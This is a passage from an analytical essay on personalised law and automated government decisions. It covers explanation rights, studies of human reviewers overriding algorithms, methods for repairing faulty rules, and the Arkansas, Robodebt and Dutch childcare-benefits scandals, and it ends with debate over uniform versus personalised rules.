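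The European consumer organisation BEUC wants official guidelines on Article 86. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the reasoning in Dun & Bradstreet should apply to the AI Act too. BEUC wants organisations to explain decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain one. It also wants people to be able to use the explanation in a complaint to the authority that supervises AI systems.

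These proposals would help people who don't know they can ask. But BEUC also hopes an explanation could reveal whether a system used biased data or had never been properly validated. An audit of the training records is more likely to reveal either problem than an explanation of one person's result.

### Canada's approach

Canada's federal government regulates its own automated decisions through the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which it issued in 2019. Before a department launches a system, it must complete a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels of impact. Each higher level brings stricter duties, including the duty to explain decisions. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

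Canada's directive requires departments to plan their explanations and reviews before anyone complains, whereas the EU rights mostly depend on someone asking. But the directive is government policy, not a statute, so a person who gets a poor explanation would normally have to challenge the decision under ordinary administrative law. The directive also relies heavily on human decision-makers in the most serious cases, which protects people only if those decision-makers notice the computer's mistakes.

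### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, examined 41 policies that required some form of human oversight. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can then blame the reviewer for a bad decision when the real mistake was adopting the system. Green proposed that agencies be required to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they use it.

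Some experiments support this pessimism. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists, who were correct 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, were correct only 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

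Officials don't necessarily trust computers more than people, though. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In another of the experiments, 904 participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made them more careful.

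Real mistakes in a working system give more direct evidence. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child abuse see a risk score from 1 to 20 and decide whether to investigate. A technical fault made the system show wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared these cases with the rest and found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. The staff had heard the call and could look up the family's history, so they had other evidence for judging the score.

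Bail judges have a poorer record of overriding algorithms' recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used differences between judges to estimate whether these overrides improved decisions. For 90 per cent of the judges, overriding made decisions less accurate than following the algorithm, and most of these judges did no better than random choice. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked, and to react less strongly to striking recent events.

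*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result from a randomised trial in Wisconsin, where judges saw a risk score in some cases, chosen at random, and not in others. The score did not significantly improve their decisions about cash bail. But following it automatically would generally have produced worse decisions than the judges made, with or without the score. Human review is unlikely to reduce the quality of decisions when following the model would produce worse decisions than the reviewer makes.

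Research in other fields has found similar results. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when people alone did better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI alone did better.

### When overrides do more harm than good

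Before most of these studies appeared, Casey and Niblett warned that officials who override odd-looking but accurate results could undo a model's benefits. They accept that people should step in when an error is obvious, but they would keep intervention to a minimum where the law needs to be predictable, where the government has promised not to change the result, or where the model is meant to avoid human bias.

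Human review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. Suppose a model produces 1,000 results, of which 50 are wrong, and an official reviews all of them. The official corrects 30 of the wrong results (60 per cent), but also wrongly overrides 5 per cent of the 950 correct ones, which adds about 48 errors. The total rises from 50 to about 68. The review would have reduced errors only if the official had wrongly overridden fewer than 30 of the correct results, or about 3.2 per cent.

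In general, let e be the share of results that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct results that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

f < c × e / (1 − e)

For a reviewer who corrects 60 per cent of the errors, this gives:

| Results that are wrong before review | Highest tolerable rate of wrong overrides |
|---|---|
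| 1% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 6.7% |
| 30% | 25.7% |

The better the model, the fewer wrong overrides a reviewer can make before adding more errors than they remove. A reviewer who improves the results of a poor model may worsen those of a good one, so an agency that upgrades its model should test its reviewers again. In the mammography experiment, the very experienced radiologists corrected 46 per cent of the wrong suggestions and departed from 18 per cent of the right ones. At those rates, they would turn 50 errors in 1,000 suggestions into about 195. If 300 of the 1,000 suggestions were wrong, they would reduce the errors slightly, to about 287. A real review would differ from this experiment, but 3.2 per cent is clearly a demanding limit.

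The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which may be wrong. If a care budget is too low, someone may go without help in the bathroom, whereas a budget that is too high costs the state money. Suppose all 50 errors are budgets that are too low, all the wrong overrides raise budgets that were already sufficient, and lawmakers consider a budget that is too low three times as bad as one that is too high. The harm is 50 × 3 = 150 before the review and 20 × 3 + 47.5 = 107.5 afterwards, so the review is now worthwhile. The tolerable rate of wrong overrides rises to about 9.5 per cent.

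So Casey and Niblett's warning holds when the model is accurate, the reviewer has no extra information, and the possible errors are about equally harmful. It is weaker when the reviewer has evidence that the model lacks, as the staff in Allegheny County did. An official who overrides the model after seeing proof that Marta's car had a previous owner is relying on evidence rather than intuition, and is unlikely to be wrong about the crash.

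An agency can estimate a reviewer's two rates by mixing results it knows to be right or wrong into the normal work. For example, if a reviewer sees 95 correct results and overrides none of them, the agency can be 95 per cent confident that the reviewer wrongly overrides less than about 3.2 per cent of correct results. The test cases must look like ordinary ones, since people who know they are being tested may be unusually careful.

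### Reviewing only the cases people appeal

Most systems review only the results that people challenge, and this changes the calculation because the challenged results should contain a larger share of errors. Suppose that 25 of the 50 wrong results are too harsh and 25 are too generous. Of the 25 people with harsh results, 20 appeal, and so do 80 people whose results were right. The reviewer is as good as before, correcting 60 per cent of the errors and spoiling 5 per cent of the correct results:

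| | No review | Review of all 1,000 | Review of 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results corrected | 0 | 30 | 12 |
| Correct results spoiled | 0 | 47.5 | 4 |
| Errors left | 50 | 67.5 | 42 |

Reviewing only the appeals takes a tenth of the work of reviewing everything. It corrects fewer errors, but it introduces so few new ones that the total number of errors falls. With this approach, the reviewer could wrongly overturn up to 15 per cent of the correct results before the review did more harm than good.

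This advantage depends on who appeals. Suppose that 95 people with correct results appeal, but only 5 of the 25 people with harsh results do, because the others are ill or cannot understand the letter. Errors are then no more common among the appeals than among the full 1,000 results. The reviewer corrects 3 errors and creates almost 5, leaving about 52 errors. A clear notice therefore helps individuals and also makes the review more accurate, because people with wrong results are more likely to recognise them and people with correct results have less reason to appeal.

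People rarely appeal against an error in their favour, so even a perfect appeal system would leave the 25 generous results in place. Such errors mostly cost money in care budgets, but they are the more dangerous kind in speed limits, because a driver whose limit is 20 km/h too high has no reason to complain and may never suspect the mistake. The agency has to look for these cases itself, for instance by reviewing a random sample of unchallenged results.

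Reviewers should also record why they changed each result, so that the agency can find errors that affect many drivers. Marta's appeal alone would look like a mistake about one car. If the agency's records showed 40 successful appeals from people who had recently bought used cars, the likely cause would be the way the program matches crashes to drivers, and many drivers who had not appealed would probably have the wrong limit too.

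## Correcting a faulty rule and repairing its effects

Suppose an agency confirms that the 40 successful appeals from buyers of used cars have one cause: its program attaches each crash to the vehicle and not to whoever was driving. The agency then has to correct the rule itself and find everyone else it has harmed. It can do this in seven steps:

1. Stop applying the rule to anyone the fault may affect.
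2. Move those people to a simple fallback rule, prepared in advance.
3. Locate the fault.
4. Repair it.
5. Retest the repaired rule on past cases.
6. Recompute the results of everyone affected, back to the day the fault began.
7. Repay what they lost, cancel their penalties or, if the rule put them in jail, release them.

The first two steps come first because an agency can take them without understanding the fault. If it waits for an explanation, it keeps harming people in the meantime. Stopping can also cost little. In the toy speed-limit example, replacing every personal limit with the best single limit would cost only about a cent more per kilometre, so a false alarm would do little damage. For care budgets, a sensible fallback is the amount each person had before the fault, with increases for people whose needs have grown since.

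### Finding the faulty part

A wrong result can come from any of five parts of the system, and each needs a different repair:

| Faulty part | What officials would notice | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The person's data | One person's result is wrong, and correcting a recorded fact puts it right | Correct the record and rerun the rule |
| The training data | Predictions are wrong for a group whose records were missing or faulty | Correct or collect the records, then retrain |
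| The model | Predictions are wrong for a group although its records are sound | Fix the code or change the model's structure |
| The objective | Predictions match what happens, but the results still seem unacceptable | Lawmakers change the goals or their weights |
| The translation into legal effect | The computed figure is right, but the law does not allow the consequence attached to it | Change that step, or change the law |

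To tell these apart, analysts can replace one part at a time and keep the others fixed. For Marta, the nurse with someone else's crash on her record, they would delete the crash and rerun the saved model. If a group of drivers crashed far more often than the model predicted, the analysts would look for similar drivers in the training records. If the records contain few such drivers, the data are the likely cause. If they contain many, and those drivers crashed often, the model is probably at fault.

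Better data cannot repair a faulty objective. If a legislature dislikes the low limits that its rule gives to tired nurses, and the nurses do crash more often, more records would only make those limits more precise. A fault in the last part of a rule can be just as hard to detect from the predictions. In Idaho, for example, the comparison with the previous year's budget could produce a wrong budget even when someone's needs had been calculated correctly.

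One kind of fault can also look like another. The used-car problem first appears as 40 errors in personal data, but if the agency only deleted those 40 crashes, the matching program could make the same mistake again. If that program also prepared the training records, the model has learned from crashes attached to the wrong people, and the agency would have to fix the program, correct the personal records and retrain the model.

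### How retraining can harm other people

An official can often fix one row of a points table without changing the rest. A neural network has no such rows, so retraining it to help one group can change results that were already correct.

Here is a small invented example. Of 1,000 people who drive at night, 100 have a certain medical condition. The right limit is 80 km/h for them and 100 for the other 900. The model has only one number for night driving, and training sets it to the average of the right limits in the records. Nobody in the original records had the condition, so all 1,000 drivers get a limit of 100. The table shows three possible repairs:

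| Repair | 900 drivers without the condition | 100 drivers with the condition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 (right) | 100 (20 too high) |
| Add the 100 missing records | 98 (2 too low) | 98 (18 too high) |
| Add them and count each one nine times | 90 (10 too low) | 90 (10 too high) |
| Add them and give the condition its own number | 100 (right) | 80 (right) |

Adding the missing records barely helps the 100 drivers with the condition and makes the other 900 drivers' correct limits slightly wrong. Counting each new record nine times, a common way to give a small group more influence, halves the error for the 100 but wrongly lowers the limits of the 900. Only the last repair works, because the model otherwise had no way to treat the two groups differently. A large network usually can, but analysts cannot choose which of its parameters will change when it learns to do so.

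The retest therefore has to count both the wrong results that the repair corrected and the correct results that it made wrong. Some results will change merely because retraining varies from run to run. To separate these changes from the effects of the repair, analysts can retrain the model 20 times with the repair and 20 times without it, then compare each person's average result.

Alternatively, the agency can leave the model unchanged and add an exception that adjusts its output, such as "subtract 20 km/h at night for drivers with this condition". Officials can read, test and remove an exception, and it affects no other drivers. But it can go out of date. If the next version of the model learns from new records that these drivers should have a night limit of 80 km/h, the exception will still reduce it to 60. Officials therefore have to recheck every exception each time the model is updated,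 and if they add dozens, the exceptions may also become too complicated to follow.

### Applying the correction to the past

A repaired rule gives the right results from now on, but to correct past results, the agency has to run it on the facts as they were on each earlier date. If a driver paid a fine for doing 90 when her limit was 79, and the corrected limit for that day is 100, the agency should refund her.

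It should also recompute the results in date order, because one wrong result can cause others. The fine may have gone on her record and lowered her limit the following year, and she may then have paid a second fine for breaking that lower limit.

Correcting a rule that was too lenient raises a question of fairness. Suppose another driver had a limit of 120, drove at 115, and should have had a limit of 100. She obeyed the rule the government gave her, so the government should lower her limit in future but not fine her for the past. Governments have more choice when the mistake involves money. They could ask people to return overpayments, but someone who relied on an official figure may already have spent the money.

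### Care hours in Arkansas

These problems occurred together in Arkansas. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) describes Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and needs help getting out of bed, washing and going to the bathroom. She joined a Medicaid programme that paid for a carer to visit her at home, and an assessor decided how often the carer would come.

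In January 2016 Arkansas merged two programmes into one, called ARChoices, and began using a computer to set participants' hours of care. The state's Department of Human Services says on its website that the federal Medicaid agency approved the merger on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. The state chose a method called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs, in which an algorithm calculated the hours from participants' answers to questions about their health and abilities.

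Many people's hours fell sharply. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, seven participants sued in a state court in January 2017, claiming that their hours had fallen by 43 per cent on average. During the litigation, their side found that the company implementing the tool had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy. The Markup (2020) reports that this error reduced the hours of hundreds of people. Participants could not have fixed it by changing their answers, because the code mishandled correct answers.

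Small changes in the answers could also change the results drastically, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. This can easily happen when a method sorts people into groups. Suppose one group gets 20 hours a week and the next gets 32. A single different answer, perhaps because a new assessor understood a question differently, could move someone into the lower group and take away 12 hours. Correcting the code for diabetes would not remove the boundary between the groups, so the state would have needed a second repair, such as more groups with smaller differences in hours between them.

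The courts stopped the cuts for other reasons. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old with Alzheimer's disease, brought the first challenge. In 2016 the federal judge in their case, D. Price Marshall, ruled that the state had not given adequate notice of how it was changing the calculation. More than 7,000 people benefited, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). In the state case, Judge Wendell Griffen's February 2017 order protected only the seven plaintiffs. In May 2018 he barred RUGs for the whole programme, because the department had not properly told the public about the change when it adopted the rule. The department could therefore have satisfied him by publishing a better notice, without correcting the code.

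Arkansas also had no approved fallback after the ban. The federal Medicaid agency told the state in an email that it had approved no alternative to the algorithm and would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. This ruled out the obvious fallback, which was to let nurses decide again, as they had before 2016. The state therefore had no approved way to follow the judge's order without breaking its agreement with the federal government. A government can prevent this by getting approval for a fallback at the same time as the main rule.

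The department responded by readopting the algorithm through an emergency rule. The programme served about 8,800 people at the time. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reports that Griffen ordered the department to stop for a second time, just over a week after his first order. Two days later he held it in contempt (Davis, *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*). According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, the state's supreme court overturned that finding by five votes to two in 2019, holding that the emergency rule had complied with Griffen's original order.

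By then the state had a new system. The plaintiffs' lawyers write in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that it was less technically complex than RUGs, but it found 30 per cent of participants ineligible for any care. Many of them lost their care immediately. The local radio station KHOZ reported that Ginger Elder lost her place in March 2019, on the day the department received her appeal.

The 30 per cent figure does not prove that the new system was wrong, because some of these people may not have qualified under the programme's rules. But a trial run on existing participants' files would have revealed the figure before launch. Nurses could then have visited a random sample of the people about to lose their care and checked whether they could manage without it.

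Making up for past harm was harder still. The lawyers explain that people who sue a US state over Medicaid can usually win only a change in what the state does next, not money for the care they missed. In Elder's case they also sued the officials personally. A federal appeals court rejected the officials' claims of immunity in December 2022. Midpage's *Ginger Elder v. Cindy Gillespie* (2022) lists among the authorities *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 Supreme Court decision that requires notice and a hearing before a government ends someone's welfare benefits. Arkansas then settled for almost $500,000 and agreed to fix its appeals, give people better reasons for cuts and keep track of key statistics.

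### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple averaging, which anyone could check with a calculator. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the welfare department took people's incomes from tax records, spread them evenly over a period, and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight.

Suppose a student earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year. She then has no income for 13 fortnights, claims benefits and reports everything correctly. Her yearly income of 26,000 dollars averages 1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden 1,000 dollars in each fortnight on benefits. When people could not explain such a difference, the department decided that they owed it money, which it could take from their later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

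The tax figure and the division could both be correct. The fault was in using the resulting average to decide benefits, because the law based them on what people actually earned in each fortnight. Government lawyers had raised this concern in late 2014, before the scheme began. But the proposal to cabinet did not mention averaging, and wrongly stated that income would be assessed in the same way as before.

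According to official figures in Beach (2026), *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It continued despite legal advice and numerous tribunal decisions that rejected averaging. The tribunal had found the fault, so complexity clearly did not prevent a correction, but its decisions in individual cases did not make the department stop using the method on everyone else. If a tribunal finds a fault that could affect other people too, a law on personalised rules could require the agency to suspend the rule or defend it before a higher court within a fixed time.

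Repairing the effects of Robodebt will have taken roughly twice as long as the scheme lasted. According to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*, most refunds went out in late 2020. People received a further A$112 million in September 2022, roughly the interest they could have earned on the money. A public inquiry then released thousands of documents about what officials had known, and two of the victims sought to reopen the settlement.

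In June 2026 Justice Beach approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million: A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to run the payments. SBS reported that about 125,000 people had registered. Most can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment, which may bring much more but requires evidence of their losses. The fixed payments should be complete by February 2027 and the individually assessed ones by July 2028.

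Paying compensation can have side effects. Without new legislation, the Robodebt payments could count as income and reduce people's current benefits, so the government is exempting them, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. Some of the harm can't be repaired. The settlement includes people who became mentally ill after losing a relative whose Robodebt had contributed to the death.

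The two settlements add up to as much as A$660.5 million, on top of the refunds. The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Australia could identify most victims by looking for debts based on averaging, but the Dutch government has had no similarly quick method. Its tax authority wrongly stopped or reclaimed childcare benefits from tens of thousands of parents, and a discriminatory algorithm was only part of the cause. Officials also stopped payments without examining individual cases, rejected claims over tiny irregularities and wrongly accused parents of deliberate abuse. Correcting the algorithm does not reveal which of these things happened to whom, so officials have had to reconstruct each family's history.

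The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of official answers to the lower house of parliament, shows how much work repair takes. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 victims among nearly 70,000 parents assessed. A quick first check had missed 14,805 of these victims, about a third, who were identified only in the full assessment. Courts had set the repair agency a deadline for deciding a case 17,937 times, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines.

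The repair had cost about €6.9 billion by then, out of €11.6 billion set aside. Each victim receives at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. These payments account for only about €1.7 billion of the total. The operation also deals with parents' debts, supports their families and compensates them for further losses, such as a lost home or business.

By June 2026 more than 20,000 parents had claimed for such losses. The original committee, which assessed each claim individually, would have needed another ten to twenty years to finish, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the minister responsible, Sandra Palmen. The government therefore now offers fixed amounts for each kind of harm, in effect replacing a personalised remedy with a general rule. Parents can still ask for an individual calculation,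 but it will probably take longer and may produce a lower figure.

Even so, it will probably miss its target of compensating everyone by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the foundation handling most of these claims was completing about 300 a month in September 2026 but needed to complete at least 675. Palmen told parliament in October that each extra year would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

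### Records to keep from the start

In the Dutch repair, officials also did not know which records they had. In 2020 they believed there was no complete register of the letters the benefits service had sent to parents before stopping their payments. If a parent said that no letter had arrived, and officials could find no copy, they accepted the parent's account. In the summer of 2024 they learned of a register of letters sent and replies received, which the benefits service was still using in its daily work. Palmen describes this in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (March 2026).

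The newspaper NRC later reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation they were not entitled to. Palmen called this incorrect, arguing that parents could qualify on several grounds and that the register shows only that a standard letter was sent, not whether anyone replied. The second argument seems to conflict with her March letter, which mentions replies. Settling the number would require reassessing every parent, which Palmen has refused to do, partly because the government promised that parents could keep the money.

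To avoid such disputes, an agency that issues personalised rules should keep the following from the first day:

- every version of the model, with its code, its training records and the dates when it was in use
- the facts the program used about each person, with the source of each fact and the date of any change
- the result that applied to each person on each date, after any rounding, exception or override
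- the objective, its weights and the legal provision that gave the result its force
- every notice, reply, appeal and payment
- every suspected fault, with who reported it, when, and what the agency did next

It also needs a catalogue of these records that its own staff can find. It should occasionally test the records by choosing a past date and a few people at random and trying to reproduce their results, because a saved model can't be run if the software it depends on no longer works.

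All this is ordinary bookkeeping for care budgets but a much bigger demand for speed limits. A driver who spends an hour a day on the road and gets a new limit every five minutes will get 4,380 limits a year. The agency could save space by storing only the facts and the model version, then recomputing a limit when someone disputes it. But those facts include each driver's location at almost every moment behind the wheel, and storing them would be the surveillance that Penney and Schneier fear.

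Deleting the records after a year would protect drivers' privacy, but it would make it impossible to repair the effects of errors found later. Australia will still be paying people in 2028 for debts it began to claim in 2015. One compromise is to give the driver the full record and let the agency keep only a short code calculated from it, which would reveal any later tampering. The driver could then prove what her limit had been without the government holding a log of her journeys. But the agency could no longer look for victims itself and would have to wait for drivers to come forward.

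## Deciding when a rule should stay general or simple

Auditing a rule, explaining it and repairing it all become harder as the rule becomes more personal, and the records alone can amount to surveillance. A government can avoid much of this trouble by personalising less. It has several options between one rule for everyone and a separate command for each person:

| Form of rule | Example | Gain in accuracy | What people can still check |
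|---|---|---|---|
| One general rule | 95 km/h for everyone | None | Anyone can read the sign and see who is breaking it |
| A few published categories | 80 for novices, 100 for others | Covers one or two large differences | Anyone can read the categories, but drivers may have to prove which one they belong to |
| Readable points table | Points for experience, tyres and night driving | Covers many traits, each with a fixed effect | Officials can check every row, and drivers can redo the sum |
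| Opaque model within published limits | Any limit the model picks between 80 and 110 | Also covers combinations of traits | Anyone can spot a result outside the limits, but only an audit can test the rest |
| Fully individual commands | A new limit for each driver every few minutes | Also adapts to the moment | Nothing without an audit and saved records |

Rules that vary by category are already common. Barry and colleagues note that some US states set different speed limits for different vehicles, or for day and night. Adding a lower limit for novice drivers would make such a rule slightly personalised.

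### How much accuracy a few categories can provide

The first few categories can bring most of the gain. Suppose drivers' ideal speed limits are spread evenly over some range, and the loss from a wrong limit grows with the square of the error, as it roughly does near the best speed. If officials divide the range into k equal bands and give each band its middle value, the total loss is 1/k² of what it would be with a single limit set at the middle of the whole range. Two bands therefore remove 75 per cent of the loss, three remove 89 per cent, and ten remove 99 per cent.

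The toy speed-limit example gives a similar result. The average cost was 31.58 cents per kilometre with one limit for everybody and 30.54 with fully personal limits. A limit of 79 km/h for the riskiest third of drivers and 110 km/h for everyone else reduced the cost to 30.77, achieving more than three quarters of the possible saving.

These figures assume that officials can put every driver in the right band, but in practice they would have to sort drivers by recorded facts. If years of experience explain only 30 per cent of the variation in ideal limits, sorting by experience can remove at most 30 per cent of the loss from error, however many categories officials use. Adding a second fact would then help more than dividing experience more finely. A points table can combine the facts, often with about the same accuracy as an opaque model.

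Published bounds on an opaque model's output cap the size of its errors, though they don't make the model more accurate. If it can only set speed limits between 80 and 110, a driver who should have 100 will never get a limit more than 20 too low or 10 too high. Poorly designed bounds can themselves cause harm. Idaho's 25 per cent step could cut a person's budget when their needs had grown, whereas a plain cap on increases would have let the budget rise by up to 25 per cent.

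### Advice and defaults that people can refuse

A government can also use a model's output without making it binding. A dashboard could recommend 80 km/h while the legal limit stays at 100, or the law could apply a personalised default unless the person chooses something else. *Personalized Behavioral Regulation Is Here* (2024) describes personalised nudges, which steer people without forcing them, as the most developed and widely used form of personalised law.

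Advice can be tailored as finely as a command, and the person receiving it can correct it using information the program lacks, such as how badly they slept. But the people who most need the advice may ignore it. Advice therefore works best where a mistake mainly hurts the person who makes it, as with many contracts, and less well where a mistake could kill someone else, as on the road.

People also need a real chance to refuse. Someone can reject a predicted will only while alive, and only if they know what the program predicted. Advice can also become a rule. If courts start to treat a driver who crashed at 95 as careless because the dashboard recommended 80, 80 has in effect become the limit. A law that introduces such advice should say whether courts may use it as evidence.

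### Whether uniform rules are unjust

Ben-Shahar and Porat think that uniform treatment can itself be unjust. A 95 km/h limit delays a driver who could safely do 126 and lets one who should stay below 79 endanger everybody nearby. If legislators know this and could prevent it, keeping the uniform rule is also a choice about who is harmed. Ben-Shahar quotes the US Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter: "there is no greater inequality than the equal treatment of unequals".

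Ben-Shahar says that under a good personalised rule each person is "a pool of one". Mayson argues in *But What Is Personalized Law?* (2022) that every rule has to generalise in some way. A model also generalises, because it can predict a driver's risk only from the records of other people like her.

Mayson also points out that personalised law tends to prescribe an outcome, such as a level of risk, whereas ordinary rules prescribe conduct. She thinks outcome rules driven by big data are likely to affect racial groups differently. Suppose every driver has to stay below the same crash risk, and the roads in a mostly Black neighbourhood are badly lit. People who live there would get lower speed limits even if they drove as carefully as everyone else. Ben-Shahar answers that personalised law could treat people who have faced greater hardship more favourably. Lawmakers would then have to agree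 which hardships count and write them into the objective.

The state should not act on some differences between people, even when they are relevant to a rule's purpose. *The Death of Law?* (Endicott and Yeung, 2021) gives the example of voting. A voting age is meant to ensure maturity, and a program might measure maturity better than age does. But a single voting age also expresses the community's refusal to rank its members' judgement, and a personalised one would end that refusal. The same objection hardly applies to driving, because governments already test drivers individually and fail some of them.

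### Choices that people should make themselves

Endicott and Yeung base their case on two principles. The first, private agency, requires the state to treat people as able to decide and act for themselves in certain crucial matters. They apply it to Porat and Strahilevitz's proposal that, when someone dies without a will, the estate should be divided according to that person's predicted wishes.

They argue that a will is an act by the person who makes it, as well as evidence of what that person wanted, and that the law gives effect to the act. Similarly, if a program sent your uncle a present, he would have no reason to thank you. If the law only aimed to satisfy preferences, an accurate program should replace written wills too, because people often fail to update them. It should also manage people's property while they are alive, and even marry them to whoever it predicts will suit them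 best. Endicott and Yeung take the absurdity of machine marriage to show that such laws do not exist to satisfy preferences.

Porat and Strahilevitz could reply that they proposed only a default. The dead person didn't choose the existing default either, so a more accurate one would take no choice away. Endicott and Yeung have a better answer to this than machine marriage: the default may have other aims, such as giving children a secure home. The dispute is then about what inheritance law is for, which better predictions cannot settle. Endicott and Yeung do not object to a program that drafts a will for someone to sign, change or ignore.

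Klass draws two distinctions that help to sort such cases. The first is between duties, such as speed limits, which restrict what a person may do, and powers, such as the power to make a will or a contract, which let a person change their legal position. The second is between fitting a rule to someone's abilities and fitting it to their preferences. A speed limit protects other people, so it makes sense to adjust it for a driver's skill but not for her love of speed. A power mainly serves the person who holds it, so preferences matter more, but the government can often just ask people what they prefer, or offer a default that they can refuse.

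### Reasons that the state can show

The second principle, public agency, requires a community to act through officials and institutions that can show their reasons. Endicott and Yeung imagine an overloaded tribunal that could hand its simpler cases either to newly qualified lawyers or to a program that predicts the tribunal's decisions perfectly. They prefer the lawyers, who would sometimes decide differently from the tribunal but would listen to arguments and respond to them. The program would only simulate a judgment, and a technical account of how it reached its result would not be a reason for the decision.

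Not every legal decision needs a stated reason. For example, no official needs to justify why east–west traffic has a green light at a given moment. Computed driving tests and personal alcohol limits could also be legitimate. A fixed blood-alcohol limit gives the police a precise rule to enforce, but it lets some impaired people drive and stops others who are fit to drive. A program that judged how each person was actually driving might serve the law's purpose better.

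A defender could answer that the legislature gives its reasons when it chooses the objective and the weights, both of which Casey and Niblett want governments to publish. Those reasons justify the general policy but don't explain the individual result. With a points table, an official can defend both the aim and the 3 points for night driving. The principle is therefore a stronger objection to opaque models than to personalisation itself. Endicott and Yeung also accept that a machine tribunal might be compatible with the rule of law if people could appeal to a human one.

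### Welfare, medicine and the imperfections of existing law

Eidenmueller links personalised law to welfarism because both start from the interests of separate individuals, and he considers welfarism a highly problematic basis for law. He warns that if a state personalised its laws without restraint, the result would be a "totalitarian dystopia". He would allow a few limited uses of personalised law and have governments concentrate on controlling personalisation by powerful companies.

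Ben-Shahar disagrees about the aims, and thinks personalised law could also match a punishment to an offender's culpability. That would need a measure of culpability, which no record contains. Eidenmueller's warning is about a whole legal system, so it is weaker against a single rule that uses a short list of facts. It still has some force because a government that has built the databases for one personalised rule can add the next more cheaply.

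Coglianese offers the most practical defence of personalised law. He accepts that it faces serious obstacles, but argues that it only has to be better than today's imperfect rules. This is the right standard, as long as the comparison includes published categories and points tables as well as uniform rules like those on road signs.

Personalised medicine, which Ben-Shahar offers as a model, is a poor guide here. Endicott and Yeung point out that a treatment aims to help one patient, whereas law serves a community and often needs uniform rules to do so, such as a rule that everyone drives on the same side of the road. Levy adds that doctors owe their patients professional duties of loyalty, which have no equivalent in legal systems. Levy would accept personalised law only in narrow areas and with strict safeguards.

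### The political value of a shared rule

People who live under the same rule can notice that it is unfair and campaign against it together. *The Political Economy of Personalized Law* (Stremitzer, 2024) argues that uniform rules make injustice easier to detect and can protect minorities, while personalisation weakens legal activism. Stremitzer also fears that bad personalised laws would be hard to get rid of, and that personalisation could degenerate into a social credit system.

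If a legislature doubles the weight on accidents in the toy example, the general limit on the signs falls from 95 to 75, and every driver and journalist knows about it the same day. When limits are personal, each driver's limit falls by a different amount, and each may think that her own record has got worse.

A shared rule can protect minorities because the majority also has to live under it, and so has a reason to keep its enforcement bearable. When a personalised rule puts the harsh results on a small group, everyone else can support it without facing them. Mayson adds that people may lose the communal experience of obeying the same rules. With personalised speed limits, drivers would also find it harder to disapprove of speeding, because they could not tell whether another car was over its limit.

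The scandals over computed decisions give this argument some support. Idaho announced its cuts in separate letters, and Robodebt continued despite a series of separate tribunal defeats. But in both countries, people could organise once they discovered that their cases shared a fault.

An agency could make such discoveries easier by publishing how many people received each limit, by district and social group, before and after every change. It could also let unions and charities submit test profiles. This would restore some of what a road sign provides, though people would still need someone to analyse the figures.

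However, shared rules don't protect everyone. If a general speed limit is unsafe for a hundred drivers with a rare medical condition, they are probably too few and too scattered to campaign successfully for a change. A personalised rule could help them without a campaign.

### What the public thinks

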